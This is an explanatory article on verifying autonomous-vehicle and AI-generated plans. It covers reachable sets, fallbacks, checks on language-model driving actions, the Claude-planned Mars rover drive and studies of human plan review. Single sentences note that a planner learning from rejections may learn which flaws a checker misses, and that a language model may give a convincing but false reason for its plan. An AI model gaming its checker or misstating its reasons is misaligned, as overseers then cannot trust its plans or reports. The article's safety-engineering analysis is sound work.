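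Suppose the warehouse vehicle drives at 1.5 m/s towards a person 9 m away, continues for two seconds and then brakes, with the same 0.3 s reaction time and 1 m/s² braking as before. It travels 4.575 m and stops after 3.8 s. Anyone who walks straight at it faster than about 1.16 m/s will meet it while it is still moving. If one simulated person in 200 does that, there is a 61% chance that 100 runs will show no collision, and the engineers need 598 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Operators of a Mars rover may have time for that many runs, but there usually isn't enough time for a vehicle in an aisle. More runs won't reveal the danger if the simulated people always step aside for vehicles.

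The main argument for checking each plan when the vehicle is about to use it is that there are too many traffic situations to simulate in advance. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff estimate the number for a scene with ten other road users, five lanes and the car itself. They describe the scene with 63 variables, each with 20 possible values, which gives 20⁶³, or about 10⁸², distinct situations. This figure exaggerates the problem because many of the situations would differ in ways that don't matter, but even a drastically smaller number would be too many to test.

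### Covering every movement within stated limits

A reachable-set check starts from the measured positions and speeds, including their possible errors, and from limits on how each person or vehicle can move. For each short interval, the software computes the area that the person could occupy and the area that the vehicle could occupy while following the plan, allowing for imperfect steering and braking. The plan passes if the two areas don't overlap in any interval.

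In the warehouse, the person starts 9 m away and walks at up to 1.6 m/s, so after *t* seconds they could be as close as 9 − 1.6*t* metres to the vehicle's starting point. The table compares this distance with the position of the vehicle's front if it drives for one second or two seconds and then brakes. All distances are in metres.

| Time | Nearest point the person could reach | Vehicle that drives for 1 s | Gap | Vehicle that drives for 2 s | Gap |
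|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 s | 7.4 | 1.5 | 5.9 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| 2 s | 5.8 | 2.755 | 3.045 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 2.8 s | 4.52 | 3.075, stopped | 1.445 | 4.075 | 0.445 |
| 3.8 s | 2.92 | 3.075, stopped | – | 4.575, stopped | −1.655 |

With one second of driving, the vehicle has stopped before anyone can touch it. The person can still walk up to it afterwards, which the criterion allows because it covers only a moving vehicle. With two seconds of driving, the areas overlap before the vehicle stops. The same result follows from the separation formula. During each second of driving the vehicle covers 1.5 m and the person up to 1.6 m, and the vehicle then needs 4.455 m to stop in time, so *t* seconds of driving require

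3.1*t* + 4.455 m

This gives 7.555 m for one second, which is less than the available 9 m, and 10.655 m for two seconds, which is more. The checker therefore approves only the first second, with braking as the fallback plan, and repeats the check before that second ends.

A check against one predicted trace would have passed the longer drive. If the software predicts that the person will stand still, the vehicle stops 4.425 m away, and the trace meets the criterion by a comfortable margin (its robustness). But that margin doesn't apply if the person starts walking. The reachable set covers both standing still and walking, so a plan that passes the set check also passes for any single prediction within the same limits, while a plan that passes for one prediction may still fail the set check.

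The proof holds only if people stay within the assumed limits. In their demonstration, Pek, Koschi and Althoff assumed that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s². Under that limit, a person standing still can cover only 4.33 m in 3.8 s, and the two-second drive would pass with 9 cm to spare. But a person can exceed the limit just by starting to walk normally, for example by reaching 1.6 m/s within 1.5 s. For a warehouse, it is safer to assume that the person moves at full speed from the start.

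#### Sets that are too large or too small

*Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) explains that software can compute the exact reachable set only in rare special cases. Software therefore computes a larger set that contains the exact one, or a smaller set that lies inside it. A plan that avoids the larger set is safe, because it also avoids the exact set. An overlap with the larger set doesn't prove that a plan is unsafe, because the overlap may lie outside the exact set. To prove that a person could reach the vehicle, the software must find an overlap with the smaller set.

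In 2.8 s, for instance, the person can reach any point within a circle of 4.48 m radius. If the software encloses the circle in a square to save time, the corners are 6.34 m from the centre. A vehicle that stops 5 m away in the direction of a corner is out of the person's reach, but the checker rejects its plan. Wetzlinger and colleagues avoid such errors by refining both kinds of set until one is accurate enough to determine whether the plan is safe. Their method also requires no manual tuning by an expert, but it applies only to systems with linear equations of motion.

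A vehicle may not have time for much refinement, since the computing effort varies with the number of road users nearby. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff therefore first compute a quick, cautious verdict from a coarse model, then refine it for as long as time remains. In the warehouse example, the coarse model could let the person walk through shelves, and the finer one could make them walk around. If time runs out early, the vehicle may stop unnecessarily, but it never treats an unsafe plan as safe for lack of time.

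#### What the collision check leaves out

People whom the sensors cannot see have no reachable set unless the engineers add one. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) put an imaginary road user at every relevant edge of the car's field of view. They compute everywhere it could go at any plausible speed and in any plausible direction. In the warehouse, the imaginary person would stand at the end of the rack that hides the side aisle. The software can ignore edges from which nobody could enter the vehicle's path. Keeping one of these by mistake wastes some computing time but doesn't change the verdict.

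A plan can also avoid everyone and still be dangerous. Stahl, Eicher and colleagues (2020), in *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a separate checker, the Supervisor, for the planner of a driverless racing car. To find the criteria, they went through every way in which the car interacts with the road, other traffic and its surroundings, and asked what could go wrong there. Besides avoiding collisions, the planned path has to start where the car really is, stay within what the engine, brakes and steering can do, follow the rules, and respect the grip of the tyres. For a car with forward acceleration *a*, speed *v* and path curvature *κ*, the total acceleration that the tyres must provide is

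√(*a*² + (*v*²*κ*)²)

If the warehouse vehicle takes a bend of 1 m radius at 2 m/s, it needs 4 m/s² of acceleration for the turn. If it also brakes at 1 m/s², it needs 4.12 m/s² in total. A floor with grip for 4.1 m/s² allows either the turn or the braking, but not both at once. This matters because a fallback plan may have to brake in a bend. The Supervisor takes the grip and the positions of all objects from other parts of the car and treats them as correct, so a wrong measurement could make it approve a plan that leaves the track.

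### Why the fallback comes first

Suppose the vehicle is 5 m from the person, and the checker looks only at the next second of driving. In that second the gap can shrink to 1.9 m at worst, so there is no collision and the plan passes. But at 1.5 m/s the vehicle needs 4.455 m to stop in time. If the person keeps walking, the checker will reject every later plan, but only rejecting the first one could have prevented the collision.

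The remedy is to accept a stretch of driving only together with a fallback that begins where the stretch ends. Orzechowski and colleagues argue for this by induction. The vehicle starts in a safe state with a verified fallback. In the warehouse, it stands at the edge of the aisle, and the fallback is to stay there. In each cycle, the planner produces a short stretch of driving followed by a new fallback. If the checker approves the combination, the new fallback replaces the old one. Otherwise, the vehicle carries out the old fallback, which the checker approved a cycle earlier. The vehicle therefore always follows a motion that has passed the check. Stahl and colleagues apply the same rule by checking both the driving path and the emergency path, and executing the previous emergency path as soon as either fails.

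The fallback also has to end somewhere the vehicle can remain. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff call a state invariably safe if the vehicle can stay free of collisions indefinitely, for example at a standstill in a suitable area. In the warehouse, the space in front of the fire door would not be suitable, so a plan whose fallback ends there should fail the check even if nobody is near.

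Pek and Althoff start the fallback at the latest point from which it still works, because designers usually want a safety system to intervene as late as possible. They call the time until that point the *time-to-react*. For the vehicle 9 m from the person, it is (9 − 4.455)/3.1, or about 1.47 s. If the checker approved the plan for the full 1.47 s, the vehicle might stop just as the person reached it, so the engineers would probably keep some of that time as a margin.

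Frequent checks help more than a late fallback. If the person stands still, the gap after one second is 7.5 m, but another full second of driving requires 7.555 m, so the checker rejects the plan and the vehicle stops almost 6 m from the person. If the checker instead approves a tenth of a second at a time, each approval requires only 4.765 m. The vehicle can then drive for 2.9 s before it has to brake, and it stops about 3 m from the person with the same guarantee. This works only if the software finishes each check within a tenth of a second.

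The stored fallback also covers computer failures. Pek, Koschi and Althoff keep the last verified fallback in redundant memory, so the car can still execute it if the hardware fails during a check, provided that the brakes and the controller that follows the stored path still work.

### Tests with cars and recorded traffic

Althoff and Dolan (2014, *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*) used reachable sets to check an automated car's plans during test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. In the best-known early demonstration in city traffic, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020, *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*) placed a verification layer between a car's planner and its controls and tested it on critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic. They aimed for *legal safety*, which means that the car never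 causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

The car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that ignored other road users. This is the most informative of the results, because such a planner contributes nothing to safety, so safety depended entirely on the layer. The layer found a fallback whenever it needed one. "Safe" here means safe as long as other road users stay within the assumed limits, so the result can't show that real road users do.

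The method first assumes that everyone drives legally, for instance that nobody enters a lane for oncoming traffic. When a road user breaks one of these rules, the software drops that assumption for that road user and computes a larger set of possible movements. This protects the car from a driver who is already on the wrong side, but a driver's first swerve may leave too little time for any fallback to work. Pek and Althoff criticize Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for assuming that others follow common-sense rules, but the objection also applies to their own method, to a lesser extent.

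Pek (2020) also reports over a hundred tests with a real car, a BMW 7-series, in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, a dissertation that BMW supported financially. The other vehicles and the pedestrians were simulated, which was a sensible precaution because in one series the planner deliberately issued random steering and acceleration commands. According to a study that Pek, Koschi and Althoff cite, a self-driving car would need to drive 440 million km to demonstrate that it is better than a human, far more than a hundred tests can cover. The proof makes much of that distance unnecessary if its assumptions hold, but engineers still need a lot of ordinary driving to find out how often people break them.

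In a Technical University of Munich press release (TUM, 2020), Althoff said that the layer caused no loss of performance in simulations built from test drives in the city. The dissertation also reports that the car did not become overly conservative in recorded traffic. Both assessments come from the developers.

### Checking actions that a language model ranked

Because the check doesn't depend on how the planner works, it can also be used with a language model. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) describes such a system for cars. The software turns the traffic scene into text and prompts the model for three driving actions, ranked from best to worst. Each of the 12 possible actions combines a speed choice (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane choice (follow, change left or change right).

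A fixed table translates each action into temporal logic, so the model doesn't write any formulas. "Stop" becomes FG(standstill), meaning the car eventually stops and stays stopped. The engineers can add three German traffic rules: keep a safe distance, do not brake abruptly without reason, and obey the speed limit. The software then computes all the states the car could reach while carrying out the action, and removes those in which the car would break a rule or collide with another vehicle at its predicted position. If no states are left at some point in the next few seconds, the action fails and the software tries the next one. If all three actions fail, the car executes a fail-safe trajectory.

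The set computed in this check is for the car itself and is slightly too large. An empty set therefore proves that the action is impossible, but a non-empty set does not quite prove that the car can carry out the action safely, because everything left in the set may be part of the excess. A trajectory planner still has to find a path inside the set, and the fail-safe trajectory has to cover cases where no such path exists.

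In one example, a car was approaching a junction at 7.7 m/s when its passenger asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o ranked accelerating into the right lane first, moving right at the same speed second, and slowing down in the current lane third. The first action left no reachable state after 2.4 s because of the vehicle ahead, and the second also failed. The third action passed, even against every movement the other vehicles could make. It failed when Lin and colleagues added the traffic rules, because the car was already going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly. The fail-safe trajectory then brought the car to a standstill.

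#### Collisions and violations

Lin and colleagues also tested SANDRA on a simulated motorway and compared it with DiLu, an earlier driving system based on a language model. They ran SANDRA with and without the traffic rules, and predicted the motion of other vehicles using either the single most likely path or the full reachable set. The table gives the results for dense traffic on four lanes, with 30 runs of 30 steps each.

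| System | Runs without a collision | Steps at a safe distance | Steps without needless hard braking | Steps with no collision or violation | Share of steps in fail-safe mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 12.1 | 14.7 | 8.0 | – |
| SANDRA, likely path, no rules | 73.3% | 17.5 | 19.5 | 10.9 | 6.8% |
| SANDRA, likely path, rules | 96.7% | 27.2 | 26.3 | 19.9 | 25.0% |
| SANDRA, full set, no rules | 100% | 21.4 | 14.3 | 14.1 | 7.4% |
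| SANDRA, full set, rules | 100% | 27.7 | 23.9 | 20.9 | 26.9% |

Across all three traffic settings, DiLu collided in 23 of 90 runs. SANDRA collided in 18 when it used the likely path alone, in one when it also applied the rules, and in none when it used the full sets. This supports the argument against relying on a single predicted trace. In the lightest traffic, SANDRA with the likely path alone collided more often than DiLu, in five runs compared with two.

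Even the best version broke at least one rule in about 30% of its steps in dense traffic. Much of this was because most runs began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead. The full sets also made the car keep larger gaps, often by braking more than the braking rule allows.

The absence of collisions is limited evidence of safety. The 90 runs lasted six seconds each, or nine minutes in total, and Lin and colleagues repeated the same ten starting situations three times in each setting. The fail-safe action was a stronger version of the simulator's "slower" command, not a computed trajectory. The results show that the parts work together, but confidence in the method's safety has to come mainly from the proof and its assumptions.

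#### Computing time

The check took 0.033 s on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 s to produce its ranking. Qwen3, a small model run on the researchers' own computer, took 0.67 s. A car at 30 m/s travels about 1 m during the check, 20 m while Qwen3 runs and 167 m while GPT-4o runs. Models and hardware have improved since, but a planner of this kind still needs a stored fallback that lasts at least until the next answer arrives.

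Checking all 12 combinations without the language model also took less time than waiting for its ranking. The software could instead check all 12 first and have the model choose only among those that passed. This would avoid waiting several seconds for three actions that all turn out to be unsafe.

### After a rejection

The simplest response to a rejection is to try the next candidate, as SANDRA does. Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, use this approach in a system that chooses among ready-made driving manoeuvres. In a simulated test, they deliberately made the conditions for a lane change too optimistic. Without a check, the car began to change lanes at 1.9 s and collided at 5.3 s with a fast vehicle coming from behind. With the check, the lane change was rejected and the software chose the next option, following the lane. The car slowed down, let the other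 vehicle pass and stayed in its lane.

If no other candidate is ready, the planner can repair the plan by changing only the part that failed. For example, when the closest distance to the person is 4 m, slowing the rejected 1.5 m/s crossing to 1.3 m/s meets both the separation requirement and the deadline. The repaired plan has to go through the whole check again, because a repair can make it fail another criterion. Slowing to 1.1 m/s would also fix the separation, but the crossing would then take 10.9 s and miss the deadline. Repair is quick when the checker reports which criterion failed and by how much, but it is of little use when the plan's basic approach was wrong.

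In that case the planner has to start again, ideally with the reason for the rejection as a new constraint. Without that constraint, a deterministic planner will propose the same plan again. Spieker and colleagues note that a second copy of a planner helps only if its output varies, and suggest adding a planner that works differently, such as a cautious conventional planner as a backup for an experimental learned one.

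If the checker sometimes passes bad plans, repeated attempts make it more likely that one will get through. For example, if the checker has an independent 1% chance of accepting each bad plan, a planner that submits 50 of them has about a 40% chance of getting at least one accepted. Engineers should limit the number of attempts and take particular care with a planner that learns from its rejections, because it may learn which flaws the checker misses.

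A moving vehicle can't wait for the search to finish, so it continues along the stretch it already has approval for and then starts the fallback. Spieker and colleagues add a step before the fallback, in which the vehicle continues its last planned manoeuvre if that still passes the check. This covers a momentary planner failure. Starting the fallback need not end the trip. Pek, Koschi and Althoff plan their fallback to be as smooth as possible, so that the car can resume its journey comfortably if a new plan passes while it is slowing down.

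The last resort in Spieker and colleagues' design is an emergency stop that doesn't have to pass any check. The car uses it when the fallback no longer works, for example because another driver has moved outside the assumed limits. By then, there may be no action that would pass, so the stop has to be simple and reliable. It may still cause harm in places where standing still is dangerous.

A vehicle that can safely wait may also ask a person for information. The warehouse vehicle can stand at the edge of the aisle for several minutes while someone looks at a camera image, although it will miss its 10 s deadline. The person can often supply a fact the software lacks, such as that the figure in the aisle is a cardboard display. Their answer should update the facts the checker uses, and the new plan should still go through the check.

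### When caution stops a vehicle for good

Some rejections clear up on their own as people move and new measurements shrink the sets, so that a plan that failed a second ago now passes. Others last as long as the situation that causes them. Suppose somebody works all day at a packing station 3.2 m from the vehicle's path, and even the slowest crossing that is still on time requires 3.48 m. Every plan is then correctly rejected under the criteria, and the vehicle has to wait at the edge of the aisle until the shift ends.

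Reachable sets make this more likely because they keep growing. A checker that required the whole 1.5 m/s crossing to be free of possible contact would have to allow for 12.8 m of walking. In most warehouses, that would rule out any crossing with a person in sight. Approving short stretches with a fallback avoids most of this problem. Stahl and colleagues point out that a racing car could never overtake if it had to avoid every movement its rivals might make, so they used the milder worst cases of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety instead.

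*Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (Da, 2022) describes a similar problem on ordinary roads. A self-driving car is trying to pass a slower vehicle in the next lane. The slower vehicle might stay in its lane or change into the other, so within a few seconds its reachable set fills both, and the car has to stay behind it. A human driver can see that one vehicle cannot block both lanes at once. Da, who works at the self-driving company QCraft, adds that a typical system replaces its plan about ten times a second, so it executes only about 1% of each ten-second trajectory.

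Da therefore proposes to check a *strategy*, which assigns a trajectory to each possible future, instead of a single trajectory. Each trajectory must avoid collisions in its own future but need not do so in the others. As long as two futures look the same to the sensors, allowing for their delay, the strategy must also prescribe the same motion for both. In the warehouse, a person ahead might step to the left or to the right. A single trajectory that passes the person on either side fails when checked against both futures. The strategy "drive on slowly, then pass on the side the person leaves free" can succeed if the vehicle has time to see which way they go. Da proves that a vehicle following such a strategy does not collide, provided one of the predicted futures comes true.

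The proof also requires the sensors to keep working, as Da acknowledges. If they fail halfway, the vehicle can't tell which future it is in and needs a fallback that works without them. Da tested the method only in simulation. It is promising for busy roads, but it complicates the check, and Stahl and colleagues want a checker simple enough for others to verify.

The acceptable level of caution is also a matter of judgement. Orzechowski and colleagues put safety before comfort and traffic flow, and accept that vehicles will be conservative in the early years. Da considers methods inadequate for practical use if they keep a car from making progress. In SANDRA's dense traffic, adding the rules to the full sets cut the average distance travelled from 88.6 to 70.1 m. A warehouse can probably tolerate such a loss more easily than a taxi service, because a late pallet seldom endangers anyone, while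 a car that brakes repeatedly on a motorway may cause a collision behind it.

At the packing station, the engineers should first change the model of the surroundings. If a guard rail forces the worker to walk 5 m to reach the path, the software can use that distance, and the 1.5 m/s crossing passes the check without loss of safety. The manager could also extend the deadline to 12 s, which would allow a crossing at 1 m/s with a separation of 2.88 m. Reducing the assumed walking speed would also get the vehicle moving, but only by assuming that the worker will never hurry. In each case, the engineers should make the vehicle report a long run of rejections, because otherwise nobody may notice that it is waiting for something that will not happen.

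## What a human needs to approve a plan

The warehouse vehicle has only seconds for a check, but Mars rover operators can spend hours on one, so people can take part. On 8 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 m along a route planned by Claude, Anthropic's language model. Two days later it drove another 246 m. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover, describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world (*NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). For the previous 28 years, people had planned rover routes as chains of waypoints, usually no more than 100 m apart.

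Claude used orbital photographs and slope data to identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, revised its waypoints and wrote the rover's commands. Engineers then ran the commands through JPL's simulation of the rover, which covered over 500,000 variables. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the engineers who reviewed the route made only minor changes. One was in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Images taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had. Sand is a serious hazard for rovers, and in 2009 it permanently trapped an earlier one, Spirit.

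NASA JPL writes that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners. This is hard to reconcile with the account of the ripples unless JPL means only the orbital images. Anthropic gives more detail, and a company has little reason to invent a gap in its model's information. But Anthropic does have a reason to call the changes minor, and neither organisation says how many there were.

The drivers had evidence from a second source, so they could find a flaw that rereading Claude's plan would not have revealed. They also had time and the authority to edit the route. Their approval would have been worth much less if any of these had been missing. A reviewer with only the orbital images would probably have repeated the planner's mistake, and a hurried one might never have opened the ground images. A reviewer who could not edit the route would have had to reject all of it because of one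 corridor, or approve it with the flaw. Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate using Claude will halve route-planning time, which is a gain as long as it doesn't reduce the time spent on review.

### When a plan looks odd

A plan can pass every safety check and still puzzle the person who has to approve it. Researchers in automated planning call a plan *explicable* if it is close to what an observer would expect. That expectation comes from the observer's model of the machine and its surroundings, which may differ from the one the planner uses.

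Suppose that, before the shift, a warehouse supervisor reviews the vehicle's plan for crossing the aisle when a person is 7 m away. She expects it to cross at 2 m/s, which would be safe on a dry floor. But the vehicle's floor sensor has detected water, so its planner assumes weaker braking and chooses 1.3 m/s. At that speed the vehicle needs 6.72 m of clearance and still crosses in 9.2 s, whereas 2 m/s would be unsafe. The plan is sensible for a wet floor but looks needlessly slow to someone who thinks the floor is dry.

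The vehicle could remove the surprise by doing what she expects, which is reasonable when the choice is harmless, such as which side of a pillar to pass. It can't do so here. The alternative is to explain the plan by correcting her model, an approach known as *model reconciliation*, which Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University developed. If *M* is the person's model, *C*(π, *M*) the cost of plan π in that model, and *C*\*(*M*) the cost of the best plan in it, then an explanation is a set of corrections *E* such that

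*C*(π, *M* + *E*) = *C*\*(*M* + *E*)

Once she accepts the corrections, the proposed plan is the best one by her own standards. A good explanation contains as few corrections as possible. Here, "the floor is wet" is enough, and a full list of the vehicle's settings would only obscure it. An explanation can also reveal a fault in the vehicle's model, as when she can see that the floor has dried and the sensor is dirty.

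People reviewing a plan often ask why it uses one value instead of another, such as a speed of 1.3 m/s rather than 2 m/s. Software can explain this by running the alternative through the checker and reporting the first criterion it fails. In this case, 2 m/s would require a separation of 11.48 m, and only 7 m is available. This result is safer to rely on than a language model's own explanation of its plan, because the model can produce a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the choice.

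The supervisor also needs to know how accurate the numbers are. If the scanner can be wrong by 0.5 m, the person may be only 6.5 m away, which is 0.22 m less than the crossing requires at 1.3 m/s. A screen that displays only "7 m available, 6.72 m required" leaves this out. If she can see the margin of error and change the plan, she can lower the speed to 1.25 m/s, at which the crossing requires 6.42 m and takes 9.6 s.

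Explicability has an awkward side. A surprising plan prompts questions, while a faulty plan that looks exactly as expected doesn't.

### Trust in plans that look right

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested whether people notice such faults. They analysed results from 248 participants recruited online. Each participant worked through six everyday tasks with an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. For each task, the assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulated environment. Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action during execution, some could do both, and some neither. All participants had to say whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

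The results for the 63 people who could only watch are the easiest to interpret, because they all judged the same plans:

| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
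| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of people trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a correct one, so their approval was almost useless for judging a plan's quality. It was not much better for predicting the outcome. The credit-card plan usually worked despite its flaw, while the trip plan was correct but usually failed because the assistant picked an unsuitable itinerary when carrying it out.

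The currency plan shows why reading alone was not enough. The task required two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The software turned each step into a single action, so the second transaction never happened. The tutorial had explained this rule, but somebody who forgot it would see nothing wrong with the plan's wording.

Editing this plan helped only a little, raising correct outcomes from none to between 10% and 13%. In the alarm task, where the original plan was already correct, editing lowered correct outcomes from about 92% to less than 80%. Participants deleted steps far more often than they added or split them. When they could edit, they also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plan. Correcting actions during execution was more useful in the trip task, where it raised correct outcomes from at most 6% to 22% or 23%,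 but most participants still accepted the wrong itinerary.

The participants were crowd workers who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, and no real money or flight was at stake. An engineer responsible for a rover would surely check a plan more carefully. Better models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. The study is still strong evidence against the assumption that people will judge a plan well simply because they can change it.

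### Adding a checker for the user

A formal check can take over part of the work that those participants did badly. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning tool for people with no training in logic. A language model, GPT-4, extracts rules from the user's request and translates them into temporal logic. The user reads each rule in ordinary language, confirms it or asks for another attempt, and sets its strictness with a slider. The language model also writes a plan, and a conventional program called a model checker tests every state of the plan against the rules. The user sees which rules the plan breaks, and the language model gets up to three attempts at a plan before the user has to adjust something.

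Twelve people tried the tool on two scenarios each, with all its features and with some or all of them removed. They rated the full version significantly higher than the plain language model for performance, usefulness and satisfaction, though not for ease of use. When the researchers removed the step for confirming rules, five of the twelve gave up after at most two attempts. One explained that if the constraints were wrong, every plan would need checking by hand anyway. This supports the idea that people want to approve the criteria as well as the plan. However, Lee and colleagues measured how good the plans seemed to participants, not how many were correct, and a reassuring interface can make plans seem better without making more of them correct.

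The sliders are also dangerous because they let users relax safety rules. When a rule is set below full strictness, the checker is less likely to test it, and breaking it doesn't invalidate the plan. In the paper's example, a safety protocol requires a counsellor to escort family members through a hospital one at a time. After several failed attempts, the counsellor lowers the strictness of a rule to 50%, hoping to escort two together. Some participants treated the sliders as a way to negotiate, and four said they didn't understand what a given percentage did. Sliders make sense for preferences, such as holding meetings in the morning, but an approval screen should not offer them for safety rules, such as the separation between a vehicle and a person.

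A person can also confirm a rule in words when the formula behind it is wrong. Under one rule in the tool's template, a robot must clean until it finishes or its battery dies. The printed formula instead requires it to clean until it finishes or the battery is *not* dead, so a charged robot satisfies the formula without cleaning anything.

### Doctors and machine-made treatment plans

In radiotherapy, a physician has to approve a treatment plan before it is used. The plan determines how the beams deliver the prescribed dose to a tumour while sparing the organs around it. *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (McIntosh, Conroy et al., 2021) compared machine-made and human-made plans for prostate cancer at a hospital in Toronto. Physicians judged both by criteria fixed in advance, without being told which was which. The first 50 cases were a simulation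 with past patients. In the next 50, the patient received the plan the physician selected.

| | Simulation | Real treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine plans judged acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Machine plans selected over the human plan | 83% | 61% |

Physicians chose the machine plans much less often once a patient's care depended on the choice, though the plans remained about as acceptable as before. In *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*, Ridley quotes the researchers' conclusion that this happened mainly because the physicians' perception and preference had changed, not the plans. The machine also cut the median time for the whole planning process from 118 to 47 hours, so needlessly refusing its plans wasted time.

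UroToday's *ASTRO 2022* (2022), a report on a conference talk by Alejandro Berlin, one of the researchers, adds that the machine's plan was better in about 80% of cases, both in the simulation and in real treatment. When it was better, physicians chose it 92% of the time in the simulation but only 71% of the time in real treatment. Berlin said the physicians may have been biased, since they tended to believe that the plans they had selected were made by humans. If he is right about which plans were better, the higher stakes made the physicians more cautious without improving their accuracy.

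The hospital went on to use the system routinely. In more than 100 further cases, physicians selected a machine plan about 80% of the time, according to UroToday. That rate doesn't show whether they had learned that the plans were good or had stopped looking so closely.

Reviewers also differ. In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Radiotherapy Contouring and Planning*, four oncologists judged a program's outlines of lymph nodes. Three of them found 72% to 100% of the outlines usable as they were or after minor edits, while the fourth found only 12% usable on the same terms. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer*, two oncologists accepted every automated plan. But for tumours in the outer part of the lung, one preferred the automated plan to the manual one in five of eight cases, and the other did so in three. Reviewers seem to agree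 more easily that a plan is good enough than on which plan is best, which is a reason to ask an approver only whether a plan is good enough.

### Faults that careful reviewers miss

These preferences don't show whether a reviewer would catch a dangerous plan. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested this by planting errors. They used a program that produces a complete prostate treatment plan once someone enters the prescription and the safety margins around the target. For five of 20 patients, they entered a wrong value, such as a dose of 66 gray instead of 60, or a margin of 3 mm where the rules required 4 to 6 mm. Five hospital physicists then reviewed all 20 plans as they normally would.

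The physicists caught most of the wrong prescriptions and never flagged a correct one. The paper's summary gives a detection rate of 80%, though its detailed counts suggest a rate closer to 70%. The physicists did much worse on margins. Two never commented on them and missed all four errors. The other three found all four but passed only two, five and ten of the 16 plans with correct margins, so the strictest objected to 18 of the 20 plans. A reviewer who objects to nearly every plan will catch nearly every error, but the objections do little to show which plans are faulty.

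The faulty plans looked good because the program had calculated their doses for the wrong target. They met every dose goal within the 3 mm margin. With the correct margin, the dose that 98% of the prostate target receives fell from a median of 59.0 to 56.2 gray, below the required 57. A warehouse screen would likewise show a pass if the checker used the dry-floor distance on a wet floor, and the reviewer could find the fault only by questioning the input.

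Extra cues did not help. Court and colleagues added "NonStandardMargin" to the names of some targets, but the physicists appear to have paid it little attention. An extra outline for comparison didn't help either, partly because different programs draw margins slightly differently. The researchers now favour default margins, a warning when somebody changes one, checklists and automatic verification. The study did not test these proposals, but their aim is right, because a program can compare 3 mm with 6 mm far more reliably than a person can measure a curved surface on a screen.

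A reviewer's attention can also lapse. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, five radiation therapists reviewed scans with planted faults. Four responded correctly to all of them. The fifth named every error aloud and understood the risk, but was distracted and approved all the scans for planning. That therapist rated their confidence in using the tool as high as the scale allowed. In a later step, every physicist failed to notice that one set of scans had missing slices.

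### Whether approval is worth the trouble

These results are a serious argument against relying on human approval, because a reviewer can approve a flawed plan that looks plausible. The best remedy is to give reviewers something to look at besides the plan, as the rover drivers had. The supervisor could mark the hazards on a camera image before she sees the proposed route, so that the route doesn't influence where she looks. She will still miss hazards that neither she nor the camera can see.

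Time pressure is a harder problem. Suppose 20 warehouse vehicles each request approval every two minutes. One supervisor would receive 600 requests an hour and have six seconds for each, with no breaks. Even the fastest crossing can wait only four seconds before it misses its deadline. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes a study of peer review in which physicians missed 45% of simulated errors in treatment plans, and the time they spent on a plan was thought to be one of the causes. It would be sensible for the warehouse supervisor to approve the criteria and typical crossings before the shift and leave individual crossings to the checker, reviewing a plan herself only when the vehicle can safely wait.

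Reviewers are more likely to fall into the habit of approving plans without looking when the planner is good. If one plan in 500 is faulty, a person who approves everything is right 99.8% of the time, and for weeks nothing will happen to correct the habit. Sending the reviewer fewer plans helps if the software selects those with small margins, unusual surroundings or disagreement between sensors. But it can also lead her to assume that anything the software doesn't flag is safe.

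Cardenas, Harms and Wang (2026), in *Parallel/Opposed*, present a debate on how far automated treatment planning should go. Cardenas argues for keeping routine human intervention to a minimum. Human planners vary widely in quality, and physicians in one study rarely agreed on what to improve, with 83% of the organs they flagged being flagged by only one of three physicians. Harms replies that people who rarely work with a system never learn how it fails, and that they look more closely at a plan when they are trying to improve it. He cites a survey in which 62% of the specialists who prepare treatment plans said that difficulty in modifying automated plans limited their usefulness, but Cardenas takes the same figure as evidence that the first plan should have been better.

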